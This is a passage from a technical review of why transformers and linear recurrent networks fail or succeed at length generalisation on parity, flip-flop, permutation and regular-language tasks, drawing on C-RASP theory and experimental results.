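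All the networks that Li and colleagues analysed in detail fell into two groups, and neither group stepped through the string or solved it at constant depth. In the first group, the results matched the doubling pattern, which they call the associative algorithm. Attention also formed a tree, with wider gaps between the important positions in later layers, although the tree was not clean and probably consisted of several overlapping trees.

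Networks in the other group used what Li and colleagues call the parity-associative algorithm. These networks first computed whether the number of swaps was even or odd, then used something like pairing to find the rest of the answer. Some attention heads in their early layers focused on the rearrangements that take an odd number of swaps. In one such network for three objects, the strongest of these heads favoured odd rearrangements at 90 per cent of the string lengths tested. In a comparable network that used the associative algorithm, no head did so at more than 4 per cent of lengths.

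Patching showed the same split, since restoring the original vectors at some middle layers recovered part of the answer but not its parity. The researchers also used probes, small classifiers trained to predict a quantity from the network's internal vectors. At around the second layer of the parity-associative networks for three objects, the probe gave the correct order a probability of about one third. This would be expected if the network had worked out only the parity, which narrows the six possible orders to three.

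Both kinds of network were accurate up to about the training length, then deteriorated quickly. Li and colleagues measured the length at which accuracy fell below 98 per cent. In the associative networks, this length was the same for the full state and for its parity. The parity-associative networks still got the parity right on strings too long for them to get the full state right. The associative networks generally remained accurate on longer strings than the parity-associative networks did.

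The associative networks likely failed so soon because training on 100 symbols never requires the network to combine information from further back than that. A lack of layers cannot explain the failure, since Pythia-160M has 12 layers, and pairing with 12 layers could in principle cover 4,096 symbols.

The difference between the algorithms appeared early in training. In one experiment, the researchers trained five GPT-2 models on a task with three objects, using the first 10 symbols of each string, then the first 25, 50 and 100. All five mastered the first 25 symbols. The two that learned the associative algorithm could extend their solution to 50 symbols, but the three that learned the parity-associative algorithm could not.

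Li and colleagues stress that these signatures are necessary but not sufficient conditions for each algorithm, so the actual computation may be more complicated. The pairing stage of the parity-associative networks is the least understood. It seemed to work differently in different runs, and Li and colleagues suspect it relied on fragile heuristics or memorisation.

No theory yet predicts which method a network will learn, and *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) lists as an open question when training favours constant-depth shortcuts over pairing or stepping through the string. In experiments by Li and colleagues, model size had little effect on which algorithm a network learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if they had already trained on text and the parity-associative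 one if they started from random weights. Changing the order of the training strings was sometimes enough to switch a network from one algorithm to the other.

Preliminary training also affected which algorithm a model learned. Models that first learned to predict only the parity of the rearrangements then learned the parity-associative algorithm, even the pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise tended to learn the associative one. Models that started from random weights always learned the associative algorithm if they first trained to predict the next symbol in strings where some rearrangements tended to occur together. The same preliminary training on completely random symbols had no effect on which algorithm they learned.

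## Other reasons transformers fail at unseen lengths

A transformer can learn a sound method on short strings and still fail on long ones, because the numbers the method works with change as strings get longer. The main problem of this kind in recurrent networks is numerical drift, while transformers have several. Experiments can distinguish these problems from a wrongly learned rule by changing only one factor.

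### Positions outside the training range

Training on strings of up to 40 symbols never exposes a transformer to the encoding for position 41. Encodings based on the distance between two symbols have the same gap, because symbols in these strings are at most 39 positions apart. Liu and colleagues used random position shifts as a control and showed that unfamiliar positions cause much of the failure on long strings.

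Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues turned this idea into a training method in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023). For each batch of strings of length n, they drew n different numbers between 1 and 2,048, sorted them, and used them as the positions. The symbols of 1101 might be at positions 87, 512, 1,340 and 1,902 in one batch and at 3, 44, 910 and 1,001 in the next. The positions still show the order of the symbols, but over many batches they cover the whole range that the network will need for long strings.

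They tested the method on the 15 tasks of the Chomsky hierarchy benchmark, using the benchmark's training and test lengths. The table gives the best of 30 runs on the regular tasks. The last two columns also take the best of five types of encoding.

| Task | Chance | No encoding | Best ordinary encoding | Best randomised encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even pairs | 50 | 50.4 | 96.4 | 100 |
| Parity | 50 | 51.9 | 51.8 | 52.6 |
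| Cycle Navigation | 20 | 61.9 | 37.6 | 73.6 |
| Simple modular arithmetic | 20 | 20.1 | 24.2 | 28.1 |

With randomised positions, the network solved even pairs completely. Parity does not need a positional encoding, but the network without one scored only 51.9 on it, so unfamiliar positions can't be the only cause of the failure on parity.

Over all 15 tasks, randomising raised the best score by 12 percentage points on average. The method extends the range of lengths but still has a limit, because the trainer has to choose the largest position in advance. Ruoss and colleagues expect a very large maximum to reduce accuracy, since training would then cover too few of the possible positions.

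Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, compared five ways of handling position on ten tasks, including parity. They tested no encoding, the sine and cosine waves of the original transformer, and three methods that use distance. Rotary encodings rotate the query and key vectors by an angle proportional to their position, so the match between a query and a key depends on how far apart they are. ALiBi subtracts a penalty that grows with distance, which favours recent symbols. The language model T5 has a learned table of adjustments in which all distances above a threshold share one entry, so even distances not seen in training have an entry.

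The networks were trained on problems of up to length 20 and tested on problems of up to length 40. Networks with no position encoding and those with T5's relative position biases did best overall, those with ALiBi came in the middle, and those with rotary or sinusoidal encodings did poorly.

This seems to conflict with the score of 50.4 on even pairs for a network without an encoding. But the networks in that earlier experiment could attend to the whole string, so without positions they received an unordered collection of symbols. In Kazemnejad and colleagues' networks, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, which provides information about order. For example, a head that attends equally to everything so far gives the start marker a weight of 1/t at place t, and the next layer can work out t from this. They prove that one layer can recover positions in such a network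 and that later layers can convert them into distances. In their trained networks, the attention patterns without an encoding were most similar to those with T5's table.

Removing the positional encoding does not guarantee success, because an implicit signal such as 1/t also takes new values on longer strings. A test at twice the training length is also fairly easy, since even a capped counter is still right three times out of four.

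Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, draw positions from a continuous range instead of a fixed set of whole numbers. They report better results on length generalisation tasks, and the method works with sine and cosine encodings, rotary encodings and ALiBi. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (2026) notes that even transformers without position encodings remain limited, because attention spreads out as the input grows.

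### The shrinking influence of one symbol

Attention turns each match score into a weight by raising e to the power of the score and dividing by the sum of the results over all positions. If all n symbols have the same score, each gets a weight of 1/n. In parity, flipping any one symbol has to reverse the answer, however small its weight is.

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that in a transformer with fixed weights, changing one input symbol changes the final activation by at most a constant divided by the input length. The constant depends on the weights, so larger weights allow a larger change at any given length. A recurrent network has no such limit, because a single flipped bit can reverse its hidden state at any length.

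In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a transformer by hand that computes parity exactly, but its margin shrinks quickly as the string gets longer. The output is positive for an odd number of 1s and negative for an even number. When n, the length of the string including a marker at the front, is even, the size of the output is 2·tanh(c)/n², where c is an adjustable constant. With c = 1, this is about 0.015 at n = 10 and 0.00015 at n = 100.

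| | n = 40 | n = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of one symbol in an equal average | 0.025 | 0.002 |
| Size of the network's output | 0.00095 | 0.0000061 |
| Probability of "odd" when the answer is odd | 0.50024 | 0.5000015 |

The network is right at both lengths because its answer depends only on whether the probability is above or below one half. But its loss is almost the same as for guessing. Hahn's theorem for parity is also about the loss, which approaches chance as strings get longer. He could not prove a limit on accuracy, and he notes that proving such transformers cannot evaluate logical formulas perfectly would settle a long-open problem in complexity theory.

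Hahn proved a limit on accuracy for hard attention, in which each head attends only to the position with the highest score. A small share of the symbols can be fixed so that they attract most of the attention, leaving the output dependent on only a bounded number of the others. On a long enough string, the network then ignores some symbols and can't compute parity.

Chiang and Cholak got around Hahn's limit on the loss by using layer normalisation, a step most transformers include that rescales each position's activations to a standard size. In its exact form, it can magnify even a tiny margin, which let them bring the loss as close to zero as they liked. Practical implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and Hahn's limit then applies again.

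Whether the shrinking weight matters depends on the task. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, measure this dependence by average sensitivity, the number of positions where flipping the symbol would change the answer, averaged over all strings of a given length. For parity, it equals the length. For majority, the task of saying whether more than half of the symbols are 1s, it is about 5 at length 41 and 18 at length 501, because a single flip changes the answer only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are almost equal. For reporting the first symbol, it is 1 at every length.

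Transformers can fail on long strings even at the first-symbol task. If the first symbol's score is 4 and every other position's is 0, the first symbol has a weight of e⁴/(e⁴ + n − 1) in a string of length n. This is 58 per cent at n = 40 but only 10 per cent at n = 500, so the other symbols can outweigh it. When Chiang and Cholak trained transformers on strings of length 10 and tested them on strings of length 1,000, accuracy was hardly better than guessing.

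They fixed this by multiplying every score by the logarithm of n. A score of 1 for the first symbol then gives it a weight of n/(2n − 1), which is about one half at any length. With this change, the trained networks were perfect at length 1,000, whatever length they had trained on.

This completely fixed the first-symbol task at the lengths tested, but it does not solve parity, where every symbol affects the answer. Hahn and Rofin prove that scaling the first layer's scores in this way does not remove the difficulty with highly sensitive functions. Other remedies also concentrate attention. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces the usual formula for attention weights with one that can give irrelevant positions a weight of exactly zero.

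*On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (2025) studies attention separately from position by using tasks in which order does not matter. When attention averages over more symbols, its output varies less, so the layers after it receive a different range of values on longer strings. Applying layer normalisation to the output of attention consistently improved accuracy at new lengths over 100 training runs. The normalisation reduced the shift in these values but did not eliminate it.

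### Exact weights that training does not find

Chiang and Cholak's two-layer parity transformer avoids the bumps described earlier, which need more units for every new count. The example string 11010 has three 1s. With the marker in front, it has six positions, numbered 0 to 5.

In the first layer, attention averages over all six positions, which gives the share of 1s, 3/6. Each position i also stores i/6, and the small network after attention compares the two values. They match only at position 3, which stores a flag of size 1/6. In the second layer, one head attends more strongly to odd positions and another to even positions. The first head's output minus the second's is positive if the flag is at an odd position. Position 3 is odd, so the answer is "odd".

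The positional encoding already marks odd and even positions, so the network does not have to learn which counts are odd. The same weights therefore work at every length, and Chiang and Cholak measured perfect accuracy on strings of up to 1,000 symbols.

They then trained transformers from random weights, with the same number of layers and heads and the same positional encodings. None learned parity, and trying many other settings did not help. Liu and colleagues' larger networks did learn parity at a fixed length when trained with the correct state as a label after every symbol.

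To see why training did not find their solution, Chiang and Cholak varied one of its weights, which multiplies the share of 1s and should equal 1. The loss rose and fell so rapidly around 1 that gradient descent would have great difficulty reaching it even from a nearby value.

Suppose the network follows the correct method, but such an error makes one weight 1.01 instead of 1. A count of 20 becomes 20.2, which is still closest to position 20, so the answer is right. A count of 100 becomes 101, which moves the flag to an odd position, so the answer is wrong. The network is right for counts below 50, wrong from about 50 to 150, and right again from about 150 to 250. It would score 100 per cent on all strings of up to 40 symbols, almost zero on random strings of 200 symbols, and almost 100 per cent on random strings of 400.

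Hahn and Rofin prove that every transformer that computes a highly sensitive function is fragile in this way. If a network with fixed weights is wide compared with its depth and computes parity, adding a random change of any size to its weights, however small, makes the average squared change in its output close to 1 or more on long enough strings. The correct output is 1 or −1, so this is as bad as outputting 0 for every string. Length generalisation on parity therefore requires almost exactly the right weights, even when the nearest exact solution works at every length.

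In one set of experiments, each transformer was trained on strings of a single length, from 4 to 30. When the task was parity, small random changes to the weights affected the output more as the length grew. When the task was to compute the majority, the first symbol or the average of the symbols, the effect was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew.

The theory describes what happens as strings become arbitrarily long, but it does not predict the length at which a particular network will fail. It covers only transformers in which every position can attend to the whole string, and it describes the shape of the loss but not the path that training takes.

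Writing out the automaton's states avoids the problem, because the sensitivity of each step does not grow with length.

Later work has made the hand-built solutions more realistic. The original's position signal, i/n, depends on the length of the string. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) removes this dependence with three layers. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, do the same with four layers, ordinary attention and no layer normalisation, and their network also works when positions can attend only to earlier ones. They also prove that one layer of fixed size is never enough, because its average sensitivity grows little faster than the square root of the length. These results settle whether suitable weights exist but leave open whether training can find them.

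Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, study how rare the suitable weights are. For single-layer transformers with scores scaled by log n, they calculate the probability that weights drawn at random from a fixed range give the right answer on every string of length n. They also train networks on lengths up to 51, with 20 seeds per task, and test them at ten times that length.

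| Task | Share of weight settings that are exact | Mean accuracy at ten times the training length |
|---|---|---|
| First symbol | does not shrink with n | 100 |
| Majority | shrinks as 1/(n log n) | 82.6 |
| Symbol at a requested place | shrinks as 1/n³ | 59.6 |
| Parity | zero on long strings | not trained |

For the third task, the share of exact settings is about 2,000 times smaller at length 500 than at length 40. The attention score has to be highest at the requested place k for every possible k, and small errors in the weights are multiplied by k or k². Zhu and Chiang redesigned the model so that the k² error no longer grows with the length of the string. This raised accuracy from 60 to 85 per cent but did not solve the problem completely. The share of exact settings is an imperfect guide to how well trained networks do. For majority, it shrinks faster with a sine and cosine encoding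 than without one, but the networks trained with the encoding did no worse.

The length of training can matter too. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (*Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, 2026) trained language models on texts of about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and tested them on texts two to four times as long. With a standard penalty on large weights, scores on the long texts peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then fell. Without the penalty, they peaked later and higher but eventually dropped to almost half of the maximum. Dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero during training, greatly reduced the decline. These tests used text, not automata, but they show that a model can get worse at handling longer inputs as training continues.

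### Rare errors on the flip-flop

The flip-flop should suit transformers, since a single head can look up the most recent write. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash et al., 2023) tests whether transformers do this reliably. Each string is a list of instructions, each followed by a bit, such as "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read 0". After every "read", the network must give the last written bit.

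The training and test strings all had 512 symbols, but they differed in the distance between a read and the last write. In training, 80 per cent of the instructions were "ignore" and the last write was on average about ten instructions back. One test used 98 per cent "ignore" instructions, so the last write was often many tens of instructions back. Another used only 10 per cent.

The transformers could appear perfect on new strings like those in training, but they made occasional errors in both tests. Their error rate varied widely between seeds and between points in the same training run. A one-layer LSTM trained on a twentieth of the data was perfect in all 100 runs.

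Two layers are enough to represent the task, so an inability to represent it can't explain this failure. *PaTH Attention* (2025) also proves that two layers that compute positional signals from the content of the string can solve the task almost perfectly up to any chosen length. Liu and colleagues suggest two ways attention goes wrong. The first is that softmax spreads attention too thinly, as in the first-symbol task.

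The second reason is that a head can put nearly all its attention on the wrong position. Suppose a head scores a write 20 points higher than an "ignore" and adds half a point for each place further along in the string, so that more recent writes score higher. A write 30 places back still outscores an "ignore" at the current position by 5 points, but a write 50 places back scores 5 points lower. For single-layer networks with a simple positional encoding, Liu and colleagues prove that attention can concentrate on the wrong position unless the weights satisfy an exact condition.

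Researchers trained 10,625 transformers with different sizes, positional encodings, dropout and other settings to find a way to prevent these errors. Some were also penalised during training for spreading attention over many positions. This penalty reduced errors about tenfold, and large dropout on the input vectors also helped when writes were rare. None of these changes reliably eliminated the errors in both tests, and sharper attention sometimes concentrated on the wrong write.

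Training on a mixture that included strings with very many and very few "ignore" instructions worked best by a wide margin. Even then, only 6 of 25 runs made no errors on the test strings. Those runs also involved no extrapolation, since their training data already included the long gaps.

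## Which regular languages transformers extend to longer strings

Even pairs and parity are both regular languages that a small automaton can recognise, but in tests by Delétang and colleagues, transformers generalised to longer strings on even pairs and not on parity. Researchers have therefore looked for a more specific property of the task that predicts success. One approach classifies tasks by the kind of memory the automaton needs, and another by the kind of program a transformer can run.

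### Four kinds of memory

Formal language theorists sort regular languages into classes by how the automaton's memory can change. Each class in the table includes the classes above it.

| What the memory can do | Formal name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Write once | R-trivial | Has an a occurred yet? |
| Overwrite | Aperiodic, or star-free | What was the last value written? |
| Count in a cycle | Solvable | Is the number of 1s even? |
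| Rearrange freely | All regular languages | What order are five objects in after a series of rearrangements? |

Like the difference automata described earlier, an automaton with write-once memory never returns to a state it has left. For example, once it moves from "no a yet" to "a seen", it stays there.

If the memory can be overwritten, the automaton can return to earlier states, as the flip-flop does whenever a new write replaces the old value. But it can't count in a cycle. After enough repetitions of any string, further repetitions don't change the state.

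The name "star-free" comes from regular expressions, where a star means "repeat any number of times, including none". The language (ab)* contains the empty string, ab, abab and so on. Every language in the overwrite class can be described without a star, using only alternatives, joining and negation. For example, (ab)* is the set of strings that don't start with b, don't end with a, and contain neither aa nor bb.

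Parity is outside the overwrite class because each 1 changes the state, no matter how many came before. The permutation task (S5) is outside both the overwrite class and the solvable class.

Li and Cotterell (2025) argue in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* that transformers can handle only the write-once class. They prove that transformers without positional encodings recognise exactly this class when every number, including those inside attention, is rounded to a fixed precision. If such a transformer spreads its attention over too many positions, each weight becomes so small that it rounds to zero, so the transformer can't keep a count that grows with the string.

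Li and Cotterell trained transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The networks scored 100 per cent on every language in the write-once class and made errors on every language outside it, whatever the seed or learning rate. Their theory rules out even (ab)*, because its automaton keeps returning to its start state. Other researchers have trained transformers that do extend (ab)* to longer strings, and they base their explanation on a programming language.

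### RASP-L and the first conjecture

RASP is a programming language whose operations match what a transformer layer can do. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) defines a restricted version, RASP-L, meant to include only programs that transformers can learn. A RASP-L program has no loops or branches, and each line applies to all positions at once and needs at most one layer. Its numbers are small integers. A program can compare two positions or move one place forwards or backwards. RASP-L excludes other arithmetic on positions, such as halving one, because a transformer might need different weights for it at each length.

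*What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization* conjectures that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy on short strings will probably extend the task to longer ones if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to represent the rule at every length, the rule must have a short RASP-L program, and the training data must be varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits the data but fails on longer strings.

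To test this, they trained transformers on four tasks with short programs and three for which they could find none. One easy task was to name the most common symbol in a string drawn from an alphabet of 52 symbols. Networks trained on strings of at most 10 symbols reached a median accuracy of 50 per cent at length 60. Another was to list the numbers between two given endpoints. Networks trained on sequences of up to 60 numbers were nearly perfect at 150, but those trained on sequences of a single length didn't generalise at all. The three hard tasks were parity, decimal addition and copying a string made of only two symbols. On parity, the networks did no better than chance on strings five or more symbols longer than any in training.

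Zhou and colleagues also changed the format of a hard task, addition, to see whether the result would change as predicted. Addition has a simpler program if the network writes the answer from the last digit to the first and labels mark the place of each digit. With this format, most networks trained on numbers of more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers that required carrying across the whole sum. None could when the format kept the labels but used the usual digit order.

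Failing to find a program doesn't prove that none exists. Zhou and colleagues had not defined RASP-L precisely enough to prove that a program doesn't exist, but C-RASP made such proofs possible.

### A C-RASP program for (ab)*

C-RASP programs count earlier positions and can add, subtract and compare those counts. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) shows how to translate any C-RASP program into a transformer with ordinary softmax attention. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) shows that, if transformers round their numbers everywhere except inside attention, those with k layers recognise exactly the same languages as C-RASP programs with k levels of counting.

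A program for (ab)* needs four lines, which it computes at every position:

1. Subtract the number of b's so far from the number of a's so far.
2. Mark the position as faulty if the result is not 0 or 1.
3. Count the faulty positions so far.
4. Accept if there are no faulty positions and the result of line 1 is 0.

The table shows the program on the string abba, which is not in the language.

| | a | b | b | a |
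|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's minus b's | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Faulty? | no | no | yes | no |
| Faulty positions so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Accept? | no | yes | no | no |

The program rejects the string, even though it has as many a's as b's, because the number of faulty positions never goes down. The same program works on strings of any length because the difference between the counts in a valid string is always 0 or 1, and none of the program's constants depends on the length.

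### Why parity and the flip-flop have no program

A C-RASP program can count the 1s in a string, but it has no operation that gives the remainder when that count is divided by two. To show that no combination of the other operations can replace it, suppose a program keeps a running total in which each 0 adds a fixed weight u and each 1 adds a fixed weight v. Reading an extra 0 or an extra 11 leaves the parity automaton in the same state. For the total to stay unchanged too, u and 2v must both be zero, so the total is the same for every string and can't be used to tell odd counts from even ones.

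Any other total drifts further and further from its starting value when certain strings are repeated. Some long prefix therefore takes all the program's totals so far from the constants it compares them with that a few more symbols can't change the result of any comparison. The program then gives the same answer whether the prefix is followed by 10 or 110, although one of the resulting strings has an odd number of 1s and the other an even number. Further levels of counting don't help, because they count positions using comparisons that no longer change.

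The flip-flop fails for the same reason. If the last value written was 1, another "write 1" leaves the state unchanged, so its weight must be zero. The weights of "write 2" and the blank must be zero by the same argument. Reading the current symbol directly doesn't help when the string ends in a blank. In (ab)*, by contrast, the automaton returns to its start state only after both an a and a b, so weights of +1 and −1 cancel.

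Huang and colleagues proved that parity and the flip-flop have no C-RASP program, even with some extra operations for positions. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) attributes the persistent rare errors that transformers make on the flip-flop to this limitation.

### What the C-RASP guarantee assumes

Huang and colleagues proved a formal version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. For each n, the learner is given the correct answers for all strings of up to n/2 symbols. It then chooses a transformer that can process up to n symbols, fits all these answers, and has close to the lowest possible complexity score. The score adds up the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and the strength of attention that depends only on position.

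The theorem states that if a task has a C-RASP program, then once the training strings are long enough, every transformer the learner chooses is correct on all strings up to twice the training length. This is because a limit on the complexity score leaves only finitely many algorithms, so sufficiently long training strings rule out every wrong one, as in Gold's argument.

According to the theorem, transformers without positional encodings can extend any task that has a plain C-RASP program to longer strings. Transformers with a learned vector for each position can also extend tasks whose programs use two further operations. One checks where a position falls in a repeating pattern, such as odd and even places, and the other looks a fixed number of places back. The language (aa)*, which contains the strings made up of an even number of a's, has a program only with these extra operations. The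 program checks whether the last position is even.

Unlike this learner, real training uses only a sample of the short strings, and gradient descent doesn't search for the lowest complexity score. The theorem also assumes that the network multiplies its attention scores by the logarithm of the string's length. It doesn't specify how long the training strings must be, and Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that no computable formula can do so for every C-RASP program. The theorem also doesn't rule out that transformers generalise to longer strings on tasks that have no C-RASP program.

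The evidence that transformers fail on such tasks is experimental. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols, chose the network's size and other settings using strings of up to 100, and tested on strings of 101 to 150. A string counted as correct only if every output was right. Of the 17 regular languages they tested, 13 had a program that used positions, and they proved that the other four had none. Networks with positional encodings generalised to the longer strings for the 13 languages and failed on the other four. Networks without positional encodings succeeded wherever a program that didn't use positions existed. Results on eight other tasks, including copying and addition, also matched the predictions.

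C-RASP also predicts success on some languages that no finite automaton can recognise. One is aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which is two levels above parity in the Chomsky hierarchy. But for each new regular language, researchers still had to find a C-RASP program or prove that none existed.

### An exact test for regular languages

Yang, Veseli and colleagues replaced this case-by-case work with an algorithm that decides whether any given regular language has a plain C-RASP program. It starts from the smallest automaton for the language and divides the states into groups, such that all the states in a group can reach one another. For each group it then goes through the following steps:

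1. Find whole-number weights for the symbols that add up to zero around every loop. This means solving a set of linear equations.
2. Compute the running total for each state. Because every loop adds up to zero, each state has a single total, however the automaton reached it. States with different totals can be told apart.
3. Relabel each symbol with the total at which it occurs, so that an a read at total 0 and an a read at total 1 become different symbols. Return to step 1 with the new symbols.
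4. Stop when another round tells no further states apart.

The language has a program exactly when, in every group, the procedure can distinguish each state from the others and from the states one step outside the group. If two states remain indistinguishable, the drift argument used for parity gives two strings that a program can't tell apart. The procedure runs in time polynomial in the number of different functions that strings define on the states. The researchers also describe a version that takes time polynomial in the size of the automaton, but their released code uses a simpler method that can take exponential time.

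The languages (ab+bbaa)* and (ab+aabb)* show how the procedure works. The plus sign means "or", so every string in the first language is a series of blocks, each either ab or bbaa. Both languages have small automata that look similar.

For (ab+bbaa)*, a has weight +1 and b has weight −1. The table shows the total weight of each unfinished block. The second count is the number of b's that brought the total to −2 minus the number of a's that brought it to 0.

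| Unfinished block | Total | Second count |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | −1 | 0 |
| bb | −2 | 1 |
| bba | −1 | 1 |

The total is the same after b and after bba, but the next symbol must be b after b and a after bba. The second count distinguishes the two cases. This works because every block that takes the total below zero reaches −2 before returning to 0, so the second count is always 0 or 1.

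In (ab+aabb)*, the running total is 1 after both a and aab, but another a can follow only in the first case. In both cases the next b takes the total from 1 to 0, so the two b's still share a symbol after relabelling. The weights in ab and in aabb must each add up to zero. Since both blocks start with the same relabelled a and end with the same relabelled b, the weights of the two middle symbols in aabb must cancel out. The running total after aab is therefore the same as after a for any choice of weights and any number of relabellings, so the language has no program.

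Yang, Veseli and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols from each of two languages, (ab+bbaa)* and (ab+aabb)*. The transformers generalised to strings of up to 150 symbols for the first language but not for the second.

The algorithm also shows that a regular language has a C-RASP program exactly when its automaton can be built by chaining together counters like the one for (ab)*. Each counter moves up and down between fixed limits and fails permanently if it goes past them. These counters replace the flip-flops and reversible machines of the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, neither of which has a C-RASP program.

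The class includes every write-once language and is contained in the overwrite class. Among the languages that need an overwritable memory, it includes brackets nested to any fixed depth but not the flip-flop. Every language in the class passes a simpler algebraic test, but so do some languages outside it, such as (ab+bba)*. For this language, the weights of a and b must satisfy a + b = 0 and a + 2b = 0, so both are zero and counting letters with these weights does not help.

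### The experiment on 125 languages

To test how well the class predicts length generalisation, Yang, Veseli and colleagues trained transformers on 125 regular languages. Some came from earlier studies, and a program generated 100 of them from random regular expressions. The transformers had to give the automaton's state after every symbol. For each language, the researchers sampled 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols and used four fifths of them for training. They then tested the transformers on 1,000 strings from each range of lengths, from 51–100 to 451–500.

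Transformers stayed close to perfect accuracy far beyond the training range on languages with a C-RASP program. On the others, their accuracy dropped sharply, usually soon after length 50. The same difference appeared with ten times as much data, and on 50 more complicated languages, for which the researchers trained networks on strings of up to 200 symbols.

The networks had no positional encodings. The researchers placed a separator between adjacent symbols of the string, and the network output the state only at the separators. At the symbols themselves, it could sometimes have worked out the state from the current symbol alone, for example if the state records whether the string so far ends in b. Yang, Veseli and colleagues argue that a network that really tracks the state should still get it right when the string contains extra symbols that don't change it.

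For each language, the researchers trained at least 54 combinations of size and learning rate and, among those that were perfect on short test strings, kept the one with the highest accuracy on the longest strings. They then tried up to 1,000 seeds until five networks were perfect on short strings, and their main results show the best of these five. The successes are therefore closer to a best case than to what a single training run would give, although averages over the five seeds showed the same difference between the two groups. The failures are stronger evidence, because even networks selected for their accuracy on long strings could not extend the languages without programs.

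These results conflict with those of Li and Cotterell, whose transformers failed on everything outside the write-once class. Yang, Veseli and colleagues suggest two reasons. Li and Cotterell tested only three languages that had a C-RASP program but were outside the write-once class, and their networks had to classify whole strings as valid or invalid, which gives a network less to learn from than training on the state after every symbol. Rounding is unlikely to explain the failures, because 32-bit numbers can easily represent attention weights spread evenly over 500 positions.

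### What the prediction leaves out

The exact test applies only to transformers without positional encodings, and adding them can change the answer. In (ab+aabb)*, the total is 1 after both a and aab, but the last symbols differ. A program that can look one place back can therefore detect an a that wrongly follows aab, and a program of this kind does recognise the language. No such test yet exists for this larger class of programs. Huang and colleagues cover only learned absolute positions, so neither theory covers rotary encodings, ALiBi or the randomised positions that improved results on the Chomsky benchmark.

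The guarantee also assumes a fixed alphabet. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension, C*-RASP, that gives a similar guarantee when the number of different symbols grows with string length, again for an idealised learner.

The theory also assumes that the network computes each answer in one pass through a fixed number of layers, so its limits don't apply to transformers that write out the states on a scratchpad or that have more layers for longer strings. Yang, Veseli and colleagues did not test pretrained language models, though they cite evidence that the limits of C-RASP also apply to those. They see networks with limited recurrence as a natural next case to study, since under some assumptions these can implement both counters and the flip-flop.

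## Linear recurrent networks on parity, counters and permutations

Linear recurrent networks have the kind of limited recurrence that Yang, Veseli and colleagues suggest studying next. Like RNNs, they carry a memory from symbol to symbol, but a computer can still process a long string in a few parallel rounds. Whether such a network can follow an automaton on strings of every length depends mostly on which matrices it can multiply its memory by.

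### The linear update

At each symbol xₜ, a linear recurrent layer updates its memory hₜ by

hₜ = A(xₜ) hₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ)

where A is a matrix and b a vector, both of which the layer computes from the current symbol. A simple RNN also multiplies its memory by a matrix, but it then applies a nonlinear function such as tanh. A linear layer leaves that function out of the update and applies nonlinear functions only to its output.

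Two successive linear updates are equivalent to a single one. If the first multiplies by A₁ and adds b₁, and the second multiplies by A₂ and adds b₂, together they multiply by A₂A₁ and add A₂b₁ + b₂. For example, "double it and add 1" followed by "triple it and add 4" is "multiply by 6 and add 7". A computer can therefore combine neighbouring updates into pairs, and pairs into fours, before computing the memory they will act on. An automaton's transition functions can be grouped in the same way. Two steps of an ordinary RNN can't, because the network applies a tanh between them.

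### Parity with a single number

A linear recurrent network can compute parity with a memory of one number that starts at 1. Each 1 in the string multiplies the memory by −1, and each 0 leaves it alone. On 1101 the memory goes to −1, 1, 1 and −1, and the final −1 means that the number of 1s is odd. The memory only takes two values, like the two states of the parity automaton, so the method works for strings of any length. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) gives an equivalent version that alternates between 0 and 1.

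Suppose instead that each 1 multiplies the memory by 0.5. The memory is positive whether the count is odd or even, so the network has to compute the parity from the memory's size. The memory is about 0.03 after 5 ones and about one millionth after 20. In 32-bit arithmetic it becomes exactly zero after about 150 ones, and the network can then no longer distinguish odd from even counts.

A linear recurrent network that multiplies its memory by 1 at each step doesn't lose what it has stored. If it also adds 1 to the memory at each 1 in the string, it keeps an exact count of the 1s. But the count grows without limit, and a later part of the network has to convert it into "odd" or "even". Transformers that count also go wrong at this conversion.

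Even a negative factor has to be almost exactly −1 to track parity on long strings. If the memory starts at 1 and each one in the input multiplies it by −0.99, its size is still 0.67 after 40 ones but less than 0.01 after 500. Training on strings of up to 40 symbols therefore hardly penalises a factor of −0.99. The usual formulas for these factors approach −1 without reaching it, although Grazzi and colleagues note that the computer can round them to exactly −1.

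### Why S4 and Mamba can't track five objects

The best-known linear recurrent networks are state-space models such as S4 and Mamba. S4 multiplies its memory by the same matrix at every symbol. Mamba computes a new matrix for each symbol, but the matrix is always diagonal, so it scales each number in the memory separately.

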